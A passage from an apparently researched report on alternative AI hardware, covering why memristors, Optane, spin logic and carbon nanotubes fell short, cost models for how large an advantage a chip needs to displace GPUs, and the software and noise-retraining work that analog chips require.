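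The partnership was weaker than it looked. LaPedus (2010) reported in *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor* that HP no longer made chips and that its deal with Hynix was non-exclusive. Williams told Brown that memristors would take sales from Hynix's flash business, so the timing of any launch mattered to Hynix. He also said that development costs at least ten times as much as research, and commercialisation ten times as much as development. On those figures, research is about 0.9% of the total cost (1 part in 111), and HP depended on another company for much of the rest.

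HP nevertheless built its most ambitious project around the device. The Machine was to be a computer with a single large pool of memristor memory in place of separate memory and storage. By April 2015, nearly three-quarters of HP's researchers were working on it. A simulated version searched 80 million images in 50 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for an HP server. But HP still had no memristor chips with which to build a real version. Hynix had so far sent wafers on which researchers could test memristors one at a time.

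Dmitri Strukov, the lead author of the 2008 paper, told MIT Technology Review that single memristors had switched trillions of times, but that nobody had shown the same for large arrays. Arrays are harder because nearly every cell must behave alike. If one cell in a million falls outside the limits, a billion-cell chip has a thousand bad cells. Cells in a dense array also share wires, so current can leak through neighbouring cells and disturb a reading. Williams had said in 2012 that any foundry could make memristors "tomorrow", but Scientific American's *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon* later reported that HP and its partners were still looking for the right combination of elements and an affordable way to add memristors to CMOS chips.

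Flash improved in the meantime, and the denser stacked chips went on sale in 2014, just after memristors had missed their date.

In June 2015 HP switched The Machine to DRAM. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," Fink said, as Engadget (2015) reported. He retired the next year, and Fortune (2016) described the computer as a research project unlikely to go on sale soon. HP's successor company showed a prototype in 2017 with 160 terabytes of DRAM. The prototype used batteries to preserve the data that memristors would have kept without power, according to TOP500's *HPE Unveils New Prototype of Memory-Driven Computer*.

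Resistive memory did reach the market, but in a different role. In 2013, the year HP had chosen for its own launch, Panasonic put it into a microcontroller, a small chip that controls a device such as a household appliance. DIGITIMES's *Infineon to use TSMC 28nm RRAM technology for next-generation automotive MCU* dates TSMC's volume production to 2021. Evertiq reported that Infineon planned to give customers samples of a car microcontroller with TSMC's memory by the end of 2023. Wong and colleagues put the largest commercially available resistive memory chip at 32 megabits. A language model with 70 billion 4-bit weights would need more than 8,000 of those chips to hold it.

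ReRAM's limited endurance makes it better suited to storing small programs that rarely change than to serving as working memory. TechRadar's *'ReRAM is the replacement for (NAND) flash'* reports that cells from Weebit Nano, an Israeli company, survive 100,000 to a million writes. At a thousand writes a second, even a cell that survives a million would wear out in less than 17 minutes. But the cells add only about 5% to the cost of a wafer, and Texas Instruments has licensed the technology. Weebit's revenue is still modest. Design & Reuse's *Weebit Nano expands licensing agreements with key customers* reports that three customer designs have been sent for manufacture.

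Computing with resistive memory is at an earlier stage. Weebit Nano joined a South Korean programme that aims to move analog in-memory computing from small test structures to large arrays (Weebit Nano, 2026). The programme targets about 200 TOPS/W, roughly 20 times what IBM measured on Hermes. In November, Weebit Nano began offering its chips as a research platform, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026). TetraMem, an American start-up, is closer to a product. It expected to begin sampling chips for wearables and sensors, not data centres, in the second half of 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *TetraMem Advances Edge AI with Multi-Level RRAM Computing SoC*.

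### Optane

Optane got much further than HP's memristors. Intel and Micron announced its underlying technology, 3D XPoint, on 28 July 2015. They said it was up to 1,000 times faster than flash, lasted up to 1,000 times longer and was ten times as dense as DRAM. It was a form of phase-change memory, so it kept its data without power. The two companies already ran a factory together in Lehi, Utah, so unlike HP, they did not need to find a manufacturer.

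The first Optane drives went on sale in 2017. They typically responded to a request in about 10 microseconds, compared with 80 to 100 for good flash drives. The original claim of a 1,000-fold speedup was about the memory cells, but a drive has other sources of delay, so the drives were only about ten times faster. Suppose a flash drive takes 90 microseconds, with 80 spent in the flash chip and 10 in the controller, connection and operating system. Making the chip 1,000 times faster cuts the total to just over 10 microseconds, which makes the drive about nine times faster.

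Intel avoided much of this delay in 2019 by selling Optane on modules that plugged into a server's memory slots. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, measured a delay of about 300 nanoseconds for random reads, roughly 300 times faster than a flash drive. But the modules now competed with DRAM, which took about 100 nanoseconds, so they had to beat it on capacity, price and the ability to keep data without power.

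Optane's hardest problem was its price. The first drive cost $1,520 for 375 gigabytes, or about $4 per gigabyte, several times the price of flash. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Emerging Memory Takes the Embedded Route*, by an analyst at the market research firm IDTechEx, argues that Optane failed because of economics, not performance. A new memory is expensive because production starts low. The high price keeps demand low, so production never grows enough to reduce the cost.

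Wright's law gives a sense of how strong this trap can be. Suppose that Optane would cost half as much per bit as DRAM if manufacturers had made equal amounts of both, and that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. With only a tenth of DRAM's cumulative production, Optane would be about 3.3 doublings behind. It would cost 2.1 times as much as it would at equal production, or about 5% more than DRAM. DRAM's actual cumulative production was far more than ten times Optane's.

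Optane also had trouble matching flash's falling prices because, unlike stacked flash, its design needed more of the expensive patterning steps for each added layer. DRAM prices then fell by roughly half during 2019, the year the memory modules came out. Optane was worth buying as memory only if it was cheaper than DRAM, so the drop removed much of its advantage just as customers were deciding whether to try it.

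Switching to Optane could also require rewriting software. In one mode, a server treated Optane as ordinary memory and used DRAM as a cache. Existing programs ran unchanged, but they lost their data when the power failed. The other mode kept the data, but programmers had to control the order in which changes reached the memory. Otherwise, a power cut halfway through an update could leave a database corrupted, and restarting the server would not fix it. Few companies would rewrite important software for a memory that only one supplier sold and that worked only with certain Intel processors.

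Micron bought Intel's share of the Lehi factory in 2019, then announced in March 2021 that it would stop developing the technology. The underused factory was costing Micron more than $400 million a year, and the company sold it to Texas Instruments. On 28 July 2022, seven years after the launch, Intel said it was winding down Optane and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

On the readiness scales, Optane reached TRL 9 and at least MRL 9, since it worked in customers' data centres and a large factory made it. It was also easier to adopt than most alternative AI hardware would be, because it was a new part for an ordinary digital computer and had a mode that needed no new software. A photonic or analog accelerator would face the same problem of low production volume and high cost, and its developer would probably have less money than Intel.

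Phase-change memory itself survives on a smaller scale. STMicroelectronics builds it into microcontrollers for cars, and IBM's Hermes uses it for analog computing.

### Spintronics

In spintronics, the same basic component succeeded in memory and failed in logic. The component is a magnetic tunnel junction, two magnetic layers with a very thin insulator between them. Its resistance is low when the layers point the same way (R_p) and higher when they point in opposite directions (R_ap). Engineers measure the contrast as

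(R_ap − R_p) / R_p

According to Wong and colleagues, the difference in resistance between the two states of a magnetic tunnel junction was about 14% in the first experiment, in 1975, at 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. It was only 18% in 1994. In 2004 two groups replaced the usual insulator with magnesium oxide and raised the difference above 200% at room temperature, so one state had more than three times the resistance of the other.

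A factor of three is enough for memory, because an ordinary CMOS amplifier can tell the two states apart. Logic is more demanding. A transistor's current typically changes by a factor of 10,000 or more between on and off, so it can switch the next transistor decisively and waste little power when off. A spin device with a small contrast needs amplifiers between its gates, which add delay and use energy.

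Companies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Science Foundation funded research on spin logic through the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), which began in 2005, according to the National Academies. The NRI aimed to demonstrate a device that could replace the CMOS transistor as a logic switch by around 2020. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) assessed spin transistors, all-spin logic, spin-wave devices and several other candidates. Although spin devices did poorly in the NRI's own benchmarks, Intel and its academic partners proposed a new spin device in 2018 that they expected to use 10 to 30 times less energy than CMOS. No spin-logic processor has reached the market.

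Magnetic memory (MRAM) has been on sale since 2006, when Freescale introduced a 4-megabit chip. Early versions switched each cell with a magnetic field from a nearby wire, which took a lot of power and could disturb neighbouring cells. Newer versions use spin-transfer torque, which theorists proposed in 1996. Electrons pass through one magnetic layer and carry their spin into a second, where they turn its magnetisation.

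MRAM's main opportunity came from the difficulty of shrinking embedded flash, which many chips use to store their own programs, below the 28-nanometre generation. MRAM needs fewer patterning masks than embedded flash and keeps working in newer generations. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2023 Update* (2023) says that TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries had announced production-ready embedded MRAM. TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* (2026) lists a 16-nanometre automotive version from TSMC and the chipmaker NXP among recent additions, and covers platforms down to 8 and 5 nanometres.

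MRAM would matter more to AI if it could replace SRAM, the fast but bulky memory used in the large caches beside a processor. IEEE cites a study in which an MRAM cache at the 5-nanometre generation took up about 43% of the area of an SRAM cache and used less energy. But caches need writes within a few nanoseconds, and switching a magnet that fast takes a large current. This current wears out the insulator and requires a bigger transistor, which reduces the area saved. A newer method, spin-orbit torque, sends the writing current through a strip beside the junction instead. It has switched cells in half a nanosecond, but the cells are larger because they need a third terminal. Even if it succeeded, magnetic memory would only store data, and CMOS logic would still do the arithmetic.

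### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. Researchers made the first nanotube transistors in 1998. Charge moves through nanotubes with little resistance, and simulations suggested that nanotube transistors, unlike the spin devices, could outperform silicon at ordinary digital logic. Their energy-delay product (the energy an operation uses multiplied by the time it takes) could be about a tenth of silicon's.

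In 2013 a Stanford team built a complete computer from 178 nanotube transistors. It handled one bit at a time and could switch between a counting program and a sorting program. In 2014 the ITRS's experts voted for carbon transistors, and IBM said it hoped to have nanotube transistors ready to replace silicon soon after 2020. IBM also promised $3 billion over five years for research on future chips, only part of it for nanotubes.

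In 2019, a team from MIT and Analog Devices built the largest demonstration, RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors that ran a short program and printed a greeting. The count had risen from 178 in six years, about one doubling a year, but that growth did not continue. A nanotube chip for neural networks that researchers at Peking University built in 2024 had about 3,000 transistors. Two demonstrations are a poor basis for a trend, but if the doubling had continued after 2019, nanotube chips would match the 208 billion transistors of Nvidia's B200 around 2042.

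Progress with carbon nanotubes is hard partly because the tubes must be very pure. About a third are metallic when they form, and a metallic tube cannot be switched off. IBM's planned transistor had six parallel tubes. Even if 99.99% of tubes were semiconducting, a chip with 208 billion such transistors would contain about 125 million metallic tubes. The MIT team made its small processor work at 99.99% purity by choosing combinations of logic gates that tolerate metallic tubes, and estimated that an ordinary design would have needed 99.999999%. The metallic tubes still waste power, however.

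The tubes also have to lie in the right places. IBM's design required them to be about 8 nanometres apart, or 125 per micrometre. In 2020 the Peking University researchers reached that density on a 10-centimetre wafer, with a purity above 99.9999%. By the same calculation, a B200-sized chip could still contain more than a million metallic tubes. A manufacturer would also have to repeat the result on much larger wafers, thousands of times a month.

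Also in 2020, the MIT team reported making carbon nanotube transistors in commercial factories at Analog Devices and SkyWater, an American foundry, using the same equipment as for silicon. They cut the time to deposit the nanotubes from two days to less than three minutes. DARPA supported the work at SkyWater through a programme to stack nanotube logic and resistive memory on one chip. Production in commercial factories removed one obstacle, but the transistors could not compete with the latest silicon. As of 2026, nanotube logic is still in research.

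Silicon transistors kept improving in the meantime. In 2014 IBM agreed to hand its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, so it would no longer have its own production line for nanotubes. Three years later, IBM and its partners showed an early version of the silicon nanosheet transistor that the most advanced chips now use. Customers got a better transistor soon after 2020, as IBM had hoped, but it was made of silicon rather than nanotubes.

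### Causes compared

The table shows our judgement of how much each cause mattered. It covers HP's memristors and spin logic but excludes the resistive and magnetic memories that reached the market.

| Cause | HP's memristors | Optane | Spin logic | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Minor: single devices switched well | None | Main: slow switching and weak signals | Minor: single transistors work well |
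| Yield | Main: no reliable dense arrays | Minor | Never tested at scale | Main: purity and placement |
| Cost | Contributing: no affordable way to add them to CMOS | Main: low production and high prices | Never tested | Unknown |
| Software | Minor: The Machine needed a new operating system | Contributing | Minor | None |
| Moving competitor | Contributing: stacked flash | Main: cheaper DRAM and flash | Contributing: better CMOS | Main: better silicon transistors |
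| Lost sponsor | Contributing: HP chose DRAM in 2015 | Final blow: Micron in 2021, Intel in 2022 | Minor | Contributing: IBM turned to silicon sheets |

A competitor that kept improving was the only factor that mattered in all four cases. Sponsors usually left after something else had gone wrong, so their departure often marks the end of a project without explaining it. Some cells for spin logic look blank because it failed in the laboratory, before anyone could learn whether cost or software would have been a problem. Such early failures make those problems look rarer than they are.

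Resistive memory, magnetic memory and phase-change memory all ended up in microcontrollers and similar chips. Embedded flash was reaching its limits, while ordinary flash and DRAM were still improving. These chips also needed little memory, so the cost per bit mattered less. A forecaster trying to predict the first use of a new device should therefore look for a job where the existing technology has stopped improving, even if the market is much smaller than the one in the company's announcements.

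### What four chosen failures can show

These cases cannot give a failure rate, since they were included partly because they failed, and a list of known failures contains only failures whatever the true rate is. Four failures would be informative if someone had picked the four technologies at random in advance, because the chance of all four failing would be 0.2% if 20% of such technologies fail and 81% if 95% do. The 23 devices that the ITRS's experts assessed in 2014 would be a fairer sample, since the experts chose the devices before anyone knew the results.

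The count also depends on how failure is defined. If success only requires a commercial product, resistive memory, magnetic memory and Optane succeeded, and only spin logic and nanotubes failed. If it requires winning a large share of the intended market, all five failed.

Optane alone shows that a technology can still fail after it reaches volume production. In 2019 it had a working product, a large factory, paying customers in data centres and the backing of Intel, one of the world's biggest chip companies. A forecaster who looked only at its readiness levels would have found nothing left to achieve, but Intel gave up on it in 2022.

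## Cost models of how large an advantage is needed to displace GPUs

Like Optane, a new AI chip will compete with products that keep improving, so a forecaster needs some idea of how much better than a GPU it must be. IEEE gives no derivation for its rule of a roughly tenfold improvement over a CMOS accelerator and doesn't specify whether performance means speed, speed per dollar or speed per watt, so the number is best treated as an expert judgement. A few simple models show where a figure like ten could come from, and when the real requirement would be higher or lower.

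### A lead that shrinks before launch

Suppose a new chip is A times better than today's GPUs and T years from launch, and GPUs improve by a fraction g each year. Its advantage over the GPUs on sale at launch is

A / (1 + g)ᵀ

With A = 10, g = 35% and T = 4, an advantage of 3.0 is left.

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). This is much faster than the rate in Epoch AI's earlier *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) reports that energy efficiency doubles about every two years.

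| Yearly improvement in GPUs | What it measures | Left of a tenfold lead after four years | Years until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Price-performance, estimate of 2024 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| 40% | Energy efficiency | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| 49% | Price-performance, 2023–2025 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 66% | Price-performance, top of the confidence interval | 1.3 | 4.5 |

If GPUs improve by 49% a year, a chip that is four years from launch needs a 9.9-fold lead over today's GPUs to have a twofold lead at launch. This is very close to IEEE's figure, though that may be a coincidence.

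In this model, delays reduce a start-up's lead. A start-up with a tenfold lead and a three-year plan expects to launch with a lead of 3.0. If it starts at TRL 4 and slips as much as the average NASA programme that started there, it launches after 5.3 years with a lead of 1.2. If development took 11 years, the median lag for past chip technologies, it would need to start with an 80-fold lead just to match GPUs at launch. Three years of data are too few to extrapolate the trend that far, but even at 30% a year, it would need about an 18-fold lead.

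The 49% figure covers a lot of variation. Epoch AI divides the combined peak performance of all chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. This ratio rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A start-up that set its targets in early 2023 and launched in mid-2024 would have kept nearly all of its lead, while one that set them in mid-2024 and launched at the end of 2025 would have lost well over half.

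Peak performance also leaves out memory bandwidth, which limits decode speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The chips sold that year evidently improved faster at inference than their peak rates suggest, so 49% may be too low for a company that wants to sell inference hardware.

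Software improvements can also shrink a new chip's advantage. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. An algorithm that runs equally well on the new chip leaves its advantage unchanged, but many improvements depend on features of GPUs. If GPU-specific improvements added only another 10% a year to the 49%, a tenfold lead would shrink to 1.4-fold in four years.

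The formula may also understate the new chip's lead, because it assumes that only GPUs improve. If the new chip's design improves by 20% a year, a tenfold lead is still 4.2-fold after four years. That rate is plausible for a photonic or analog chip, since its converters are made in CMOS and benefit from some of the same progress as GPUs. But engineers have to finalize the design well before launch, and from then on only the GPUs improve.

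### The work that stays on the GPU

Amdahl's law reduces the advantage further. If a chip takes over a share x of the work and does it s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − x) + x/s)

With x = 60% and s = 3.0, the gain is 1.67. If s is 2.0, the lead that remains at Epoch AI's latest rate, the gain falls to about 1.4. The same formula works for energy or cost if x is the share of energy or cost.

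A buyer who wants to double the performance of the whole system can solve the formula for the advantage the chip needs. The last column below assumes that the chip is four years from launch and that GPUs improve by 49% a year.

| Share of the work taken over | Speed-up needed at launch | Speed-up needed today |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 11 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 13 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 30 |
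| 50% | Impossible | Impossible |

A tenfold advantage is roughly enough to displace GPUs if a chip can do nearly all of the work, but far too small if it can do only 60%. This is a good reason to ask any company that announces a speed-up what share of a real model's running time the speed-up covers.

Photonics illustrates both effects. IEEE estimated in 2023 that a photonic multiplier could use 2 to 10 femtojoules for each multiplication and addition, 50 to 500 times less than the 500 to 1,000 used by the best digital hardware. Nvidia's B200, at its rated power and peak 8-bit rate, already uses only about 440 femtojoules, including memory. If multiplication accounts for 60% of a system's energy, making it 500 times more efficient reduces total energy use by a factor of less than 2.5.

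Adding the converters lowers the advantage again. In simulations by Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, the highest ceiling was 15 TOPS/W, which is 3.3 times the B200's 8-bit rating. If GPUs became 40% more efficient each year, they would pass that ceiling in less than four years. They may not keep up that pace, since 16-bit efficiency rose by only about 27% a year between the H100 and the B200, which came two years later. Better converters would also raise the photonic ceiling.

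### Market size and fixed costs

A specialised chip also has to repay the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, modelled the choice between specialised chips and the universal processors found in ordinary computers. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could instead get a series of universal chips, each better than the last. The specialised chip is the better choice if its initial speed-up S satisfies

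S ≥ (eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT)

where r = ln(1 + g), g is now the yearly improvement in universal chips, and T is the number of years that the series lasts for the same money. The right-hand side is the average performance of the series, compared with its first chip.

The number of years depends on how many specialised chips the maker can sell:

T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κN))

Here m is how long a buyer keeps each universal chip, F is the fixed cost of the specialised design, κ is the cost of producing one chip and N is the number produced. The factor of a half comes from assuming that fixed costs make up half the cost of a universal chip. When N is small, F is spread over few specialised chips, so each one has a higher price, and the same money would buy more universal chips, one after another.

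Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a maker would have to sell, using a fixed cost of $30 million, a production cost of $50 and a replacement time of four years.

| Speed-up | Universal chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Universal chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

When universal processors began improving more slowly, specialised chips needed far fewer customers to be viable, and GPUs were among the main beneficiaries. Photonic and analog chips have not yet been helped in the same way, because they have to displace GPUs, which have not slowed down. GPU price-performance has been improving by 49% a year, about as fast as that of universal processors at their peak.

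The fixed cost may be manageable because AI accelerators sell for so much. The required volume is proportional to F/κ. With an invented fixed cost of $500 million and a production cost of $5,000, a tenfold speed-up would pay off at about 28,000 chips and a twofold one at about 174,000. If the company also had to develop a new manufacturing process and F rose to $5 billion, the figures would be 280,000 and 1.7 million. The last figure is close to a tenth of a year's shipments at the late-2025 rate, counted in H100-sized chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so a challenger would have to expand its output that fast just to keep its share.

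The model has two weaknesses for AI hardware. In the case with a tenfold speed-up and 167,000 chips, the buyer has to use the specialised chip for about nine years, but an analog chip bought today probably could not run the leading models of 2035. The model also assumes that buyers of universal chips upgrade continuously, which understates the value of small speed-ups. In the twofold case at 48% a year, T is only 3.2 years, so a real buyer who replaced chips every four years would still be using their first universal chip. The model is therefore better at showing which way the threshold moves than at giving its exact value. Thompson and Spanuth also add the cost of rewriting software, at $11 a line, which raises every threshold.

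### What an energy saving is worth

Developers of many alternative chips promise to save energy rather than money, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Epoch AI gives about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs for the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Running at full power all year, it would use about 9.6 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $675 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If Amazon writes off the capital over five years, that adds $7 billion a year, so electricity makes up about 9% of the combined cost.

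A chip that cost the same as a GPU but used a tenth of the energy would therefore reduce the total by only about 8%. Even a chip that used no energy would save at most 9%.

This leaves out the equipment that supplies power and removes heat. If a third of the capital pays for buildings, power supply and cooling, and that third would shrink in proportion to energy use, then about 39% of the total cost depends on energy. The tenfold more efficient chip would then save 35%, giving the buyer about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar. This is probably near the upper limit, because buildings last longer than five years and some of their cost doesn't depend on power.

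So a tenfold advantage in energy is worth far less than a tenfold advantage in price. The energy savings can also be cancelled out if the chip is expensive to make. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list Lightmatter's processor at 0.047 trillion operations a second per square millimetre. The B200 reaches about 1.4 at the same precision, so Lightmatter's processor would need about 30 times as much chip area to match it.

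### How digital challengers fared

Several companies have already tried to compete with GPUs using digital CMOS chips. They had an easier task than a photonic or analog company would, because they could use existing factories and ordinary arithmetic.

Google had the most success. According to Thompson and Spanuth, the company calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data-centre capacity. It designed the tensor processing unit (TPU) instead, at a fixed cost that experts put at tens of millions of dollars. Google claimed a performance gain equal to seven years of Moore's law, or about 11-fold if performance doubles every two years. By that figure, the first TPU roughly met IEEE's standard. Google was also a guaranteed customer for the chip, wrote its own software and knew which models it wanted to run.

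The TPU's advantage today looks smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but it compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges its customers. If 60% of the GB300's price were margin, the two chips would offer the same peak performance per dollar of production cost, and Nvidia's gross margin has recently been above 70%. Google's saving may come mostly from not paying that margin. A start-up selling to outsiders needs a margin of its own, and Nvidia could respond by cutting its prices. If Nvidia halved them, a challenger's threefold advantage in performance per dollar would fall to 1.5 times.

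Google began using TPUs in its data centres in 2015, and by late 2025 it was the only company besides Nvidia with more than 10% of newly shipped AI compute. TPUs therefore took at most a decade to go from first use to a tenth of newly shipped AI compute, with one of the world's richest companies as the customer. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

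Amazon's Trainium2 shows that a much smaller advantage can be enough. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* quotes Amazon as claiming about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs and reporting that the chip is largely sold out. Amazon rents the chips through its cloud, so customers can try them without buying hardware. Demand for all kinds of AI chips has also exceeded supply, so it is hard to tell how well Trainium2 would have sold if GPUs had been easy to get.

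Three start-ups took a bolder approach and kept the weights in memory on the processor, as IBM's NorthPole does.

- **Cerebras** makes processors the size of a whole wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of memory. In 2024 it reported 450 tokens a second for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, about eight times the limit for a single B200, although several GPUs working together can exceed that limit. One customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi, provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy computing from it in a deal worth more than $10 billion.
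- **Groq** built small chips with 230 megabytes of memory each, so a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights needs about 300 of them. It won customers with its speed. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed its technology and hired its founder, so the strongest competitor gained access to Groq's advantage.
- **Graphcore**, a British company, raised about $700 million but had revenue of only $2.7 million in 2022. SoftBank bought it in 2024. Its processors had 900 megabytes of memory each, and language models soon became far too large for one or even a few of them.

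Epoch AI's price-performance data do not cover Cerebras or Groq, so there is no comparable estimate of their advantage per dollar. They sold speed for a single user, which memory bandwidth limits on GPUs. That lead is more durable than one in peak arithmetic, because GPU memory bandwidth improves more slowly. Cerebras and Google also had a customer large enough to justify production before the wider market was convinced, which Graphcore never found. These five companies were chosen because they are well known, so they are no basis for estimating a success rate, but they suggest that a tenfold advantage is not always necessary. A buyer who controls the software, or who badly needs what the new chip does best, will accept a smaller one.

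### When power or chips are scarce

The models so far assume that a buyer can get as many GPUs and as much electricity as it can pay for. If either is in short supply, an alternative with a smaller advantage may be worth buying. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that demand for computing has been growing faster than the energy efficiency of AI hardware, and a new gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

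Suppose the New Carlisle site can't get any more power and earns $10 billion a year. Chips that did 1.5 times as much work per watt would raise that to $15 billion, provided the extra output sold at the same price. The owner could then spend up to $5 billion a year more on the new chips without reducing its profit. If two-thirds of the $35 billion went on computing hardware, that hardware costs about $4.7 billion a year, so spending the full $5 billion extra would mean paying 38% more for each unit of computing. Without the power limit, the same chips would be hard to sell at any premium.

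The advantage must still exist when the owner is ready to install the chips. If GPUs become 40% more efficient each year, a 1.5-fold advantage would disappear in about 14 months, and GPU efficiency would double in the time it takes to build a new gigawatt site.

A shortage of chips could help a challenger even more. Only a few factories can make the most advanced GPUs, while analog, photonic and some digital accelerators can use older production lines. Groq's first chips, for example, used a 14-nanometre process when Nvidia was using much newer ones. Older lines also lower the fixed cost of a specialised chip, which Thompson and Spanuth put at about $80 million on leading-edge technology in 2018 and about $30 million on an older generation. If a buyer can't get another GPU at any reasonable price, a new chip is worth buying as long as it earns more than it costs to buy and run, even if it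 is no better than a GPU.

This argument has limits. A chip from an older production line that used more energy than a GPU would not help a buyer who is also short of power. Many accelerators need the same high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging as GPUs, so they would run into the same shortages even if their processors came from another factory. A company that starts designing a chip because GPUs are scarce in 2026 will need them to still be scarce when the chip launches, and chipmakers will have had several years to build more factories by then.

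## Software and design tools for new hardware

Even if a new chip beats GPUs on cost, it is useless to a buyer whose models do not run on it. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. Several layers of software connect PyTorch code to the hardware, and a company with an unusual chip has to write its own version of most of them.

### From PyTorch to the chip

In PyTorch, a model is a series of operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or normalising a list of numbers. A graph compiler merges and reorders these operations to save time and memory. Kernels, which are small programs tuned for one type of chip, carry them out. The driver loads the kernels and moves data to and from the chip.

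| Layer | What a GPU maker supplies | What the maker of an analog or photonic chip must add |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Support for nearly every operation | A list of supported operations, and a way to send the rest elsewhere |
| Graph compiler | Rules for merging operations and placing data | Rules for dividing matrices among arrays and splitting work between analog and digital circuits |
| Kernels | Fast programs for each operation | Settings for converters, voltages or lasers |
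| Driver | Loading, data transfer and error reports | Writing weights into devices, calibration and correction for drift |

Models with 8 billion weights commonly contain matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. GPUs already have kernels for matrices of this size. On an analog chip with 512-by-512 arrays, the compiler has to cut each matrix into 64 tiles, assign each tile to an array and have digital circuits add up the partial results.

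Analog designs usually leave attention to digital circuits because the matrices used in attention change with the text. Attention's share of the work grows as the text gets longer. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, each new token takes about 14 billion operations with the layers' stored weights, plus about half a million attention operations for every earlier token. After about 27,000 tokens, attention accounts for half of the arithmetic. If running time were proportional to the amount of arithmetic, an infinitely fast analog chip could only double the model's speed at that length.

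Sending unsupported operations to a separate GPU adds delays. Each of the model's 32 layers switches from digital to analog work and back at least four times, so each token requires at least 128 round trips. At an assumed 5 microseconds each, these would add at least 0.64 milliseconds per token, about a third of the 2 milliseconds a B200 takes to read all of the model's 16-bit weights. Analog designers therefore prefer to put digital units on the same chip.

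### What fails on a different chip

Software written for GPUs has run poorly even on other digital chips built for neural networks. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) ran the standard tests for 63 PyTorch functions on a GPU and on Google's TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the functions failed some or all of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. Popular functions did no better than rare ones. Among the functions that ran on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU.

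These results are old and probably exaggerate the difficulty of moving a real model. The worst function, which sorts numbers, took about 6,000 times as long on the TPU, but the convolution central to many image classifiers took only 46% longer. Many of the tests were also so small that fixed delays may have accounted for most of the measured time. Google's own framework, JAX, had a failure rate of only 3% on the TPU. The chip could run neural networks well if developers used the software Google designed for it.

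Code that runs correctly may still run slowly. *KernelGenBench* (2026) tested AI-written kernels for 110 PyTorch operations on six hardware platforms that share a programming language. One AI system wrote correct kernels for 83–96% of the operations on each platform, but its kernels ran at 0.86 times the speed of the benchmark's baseline on Nvidia's hardware and only 0.18 times on another platform.

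### Retraining a model for noise

On analog hardware, a correct program can still give wrong answers. Calibration corrects constant errors, such as a converter that always reads too high. Writing the weights also introduces random errors, which calibration doesn't correct, so developers train the model to tolerate them.

The work on analog foundation models by Büchel and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what this costs. They had each of their two small models generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to imitate the original while they disturbed its weights. At each step, they replaced a weight W with

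W + γ × W_max × τ

where W_max is the largest weight in the same column, τ is a random number from a normal distribution and γ is 0.02 to 0.03. They also clipped the largest weights, which helped even more than the noise did. The largest weight determines how the chip converts weights into conductances, so one extreme value squeezes all the others into a small part of the range.

The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks and shows one of them, a set of school maths problems, separately. The simulated noise is based on measurements of IBM's Hermes chip.

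| | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, maths | Llama 3.2 1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, digital | 70.0% | 79.9% | 45.5% |
| Original model, with analog noise | 62.0% | 58.5% | 35.7% |
| Retrained model, with analog noise | 66.2% | 71.4% | 40.9% |

Retraining recovered about half of the lost accuracy, even though the retrained models also had to work with 8-bit inputs and outputs. The remaining loss was largest in maths, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong. This loss is a serious drawback for a frontier developer, because customers pay for small differences in ability.

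Noise may also affect safety. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests on digital hardware but about 73% with noise, though the second figure varied a lot between trials. The retrained version refused about 81%. A developer would have to repeat its safety tests for the analog version.

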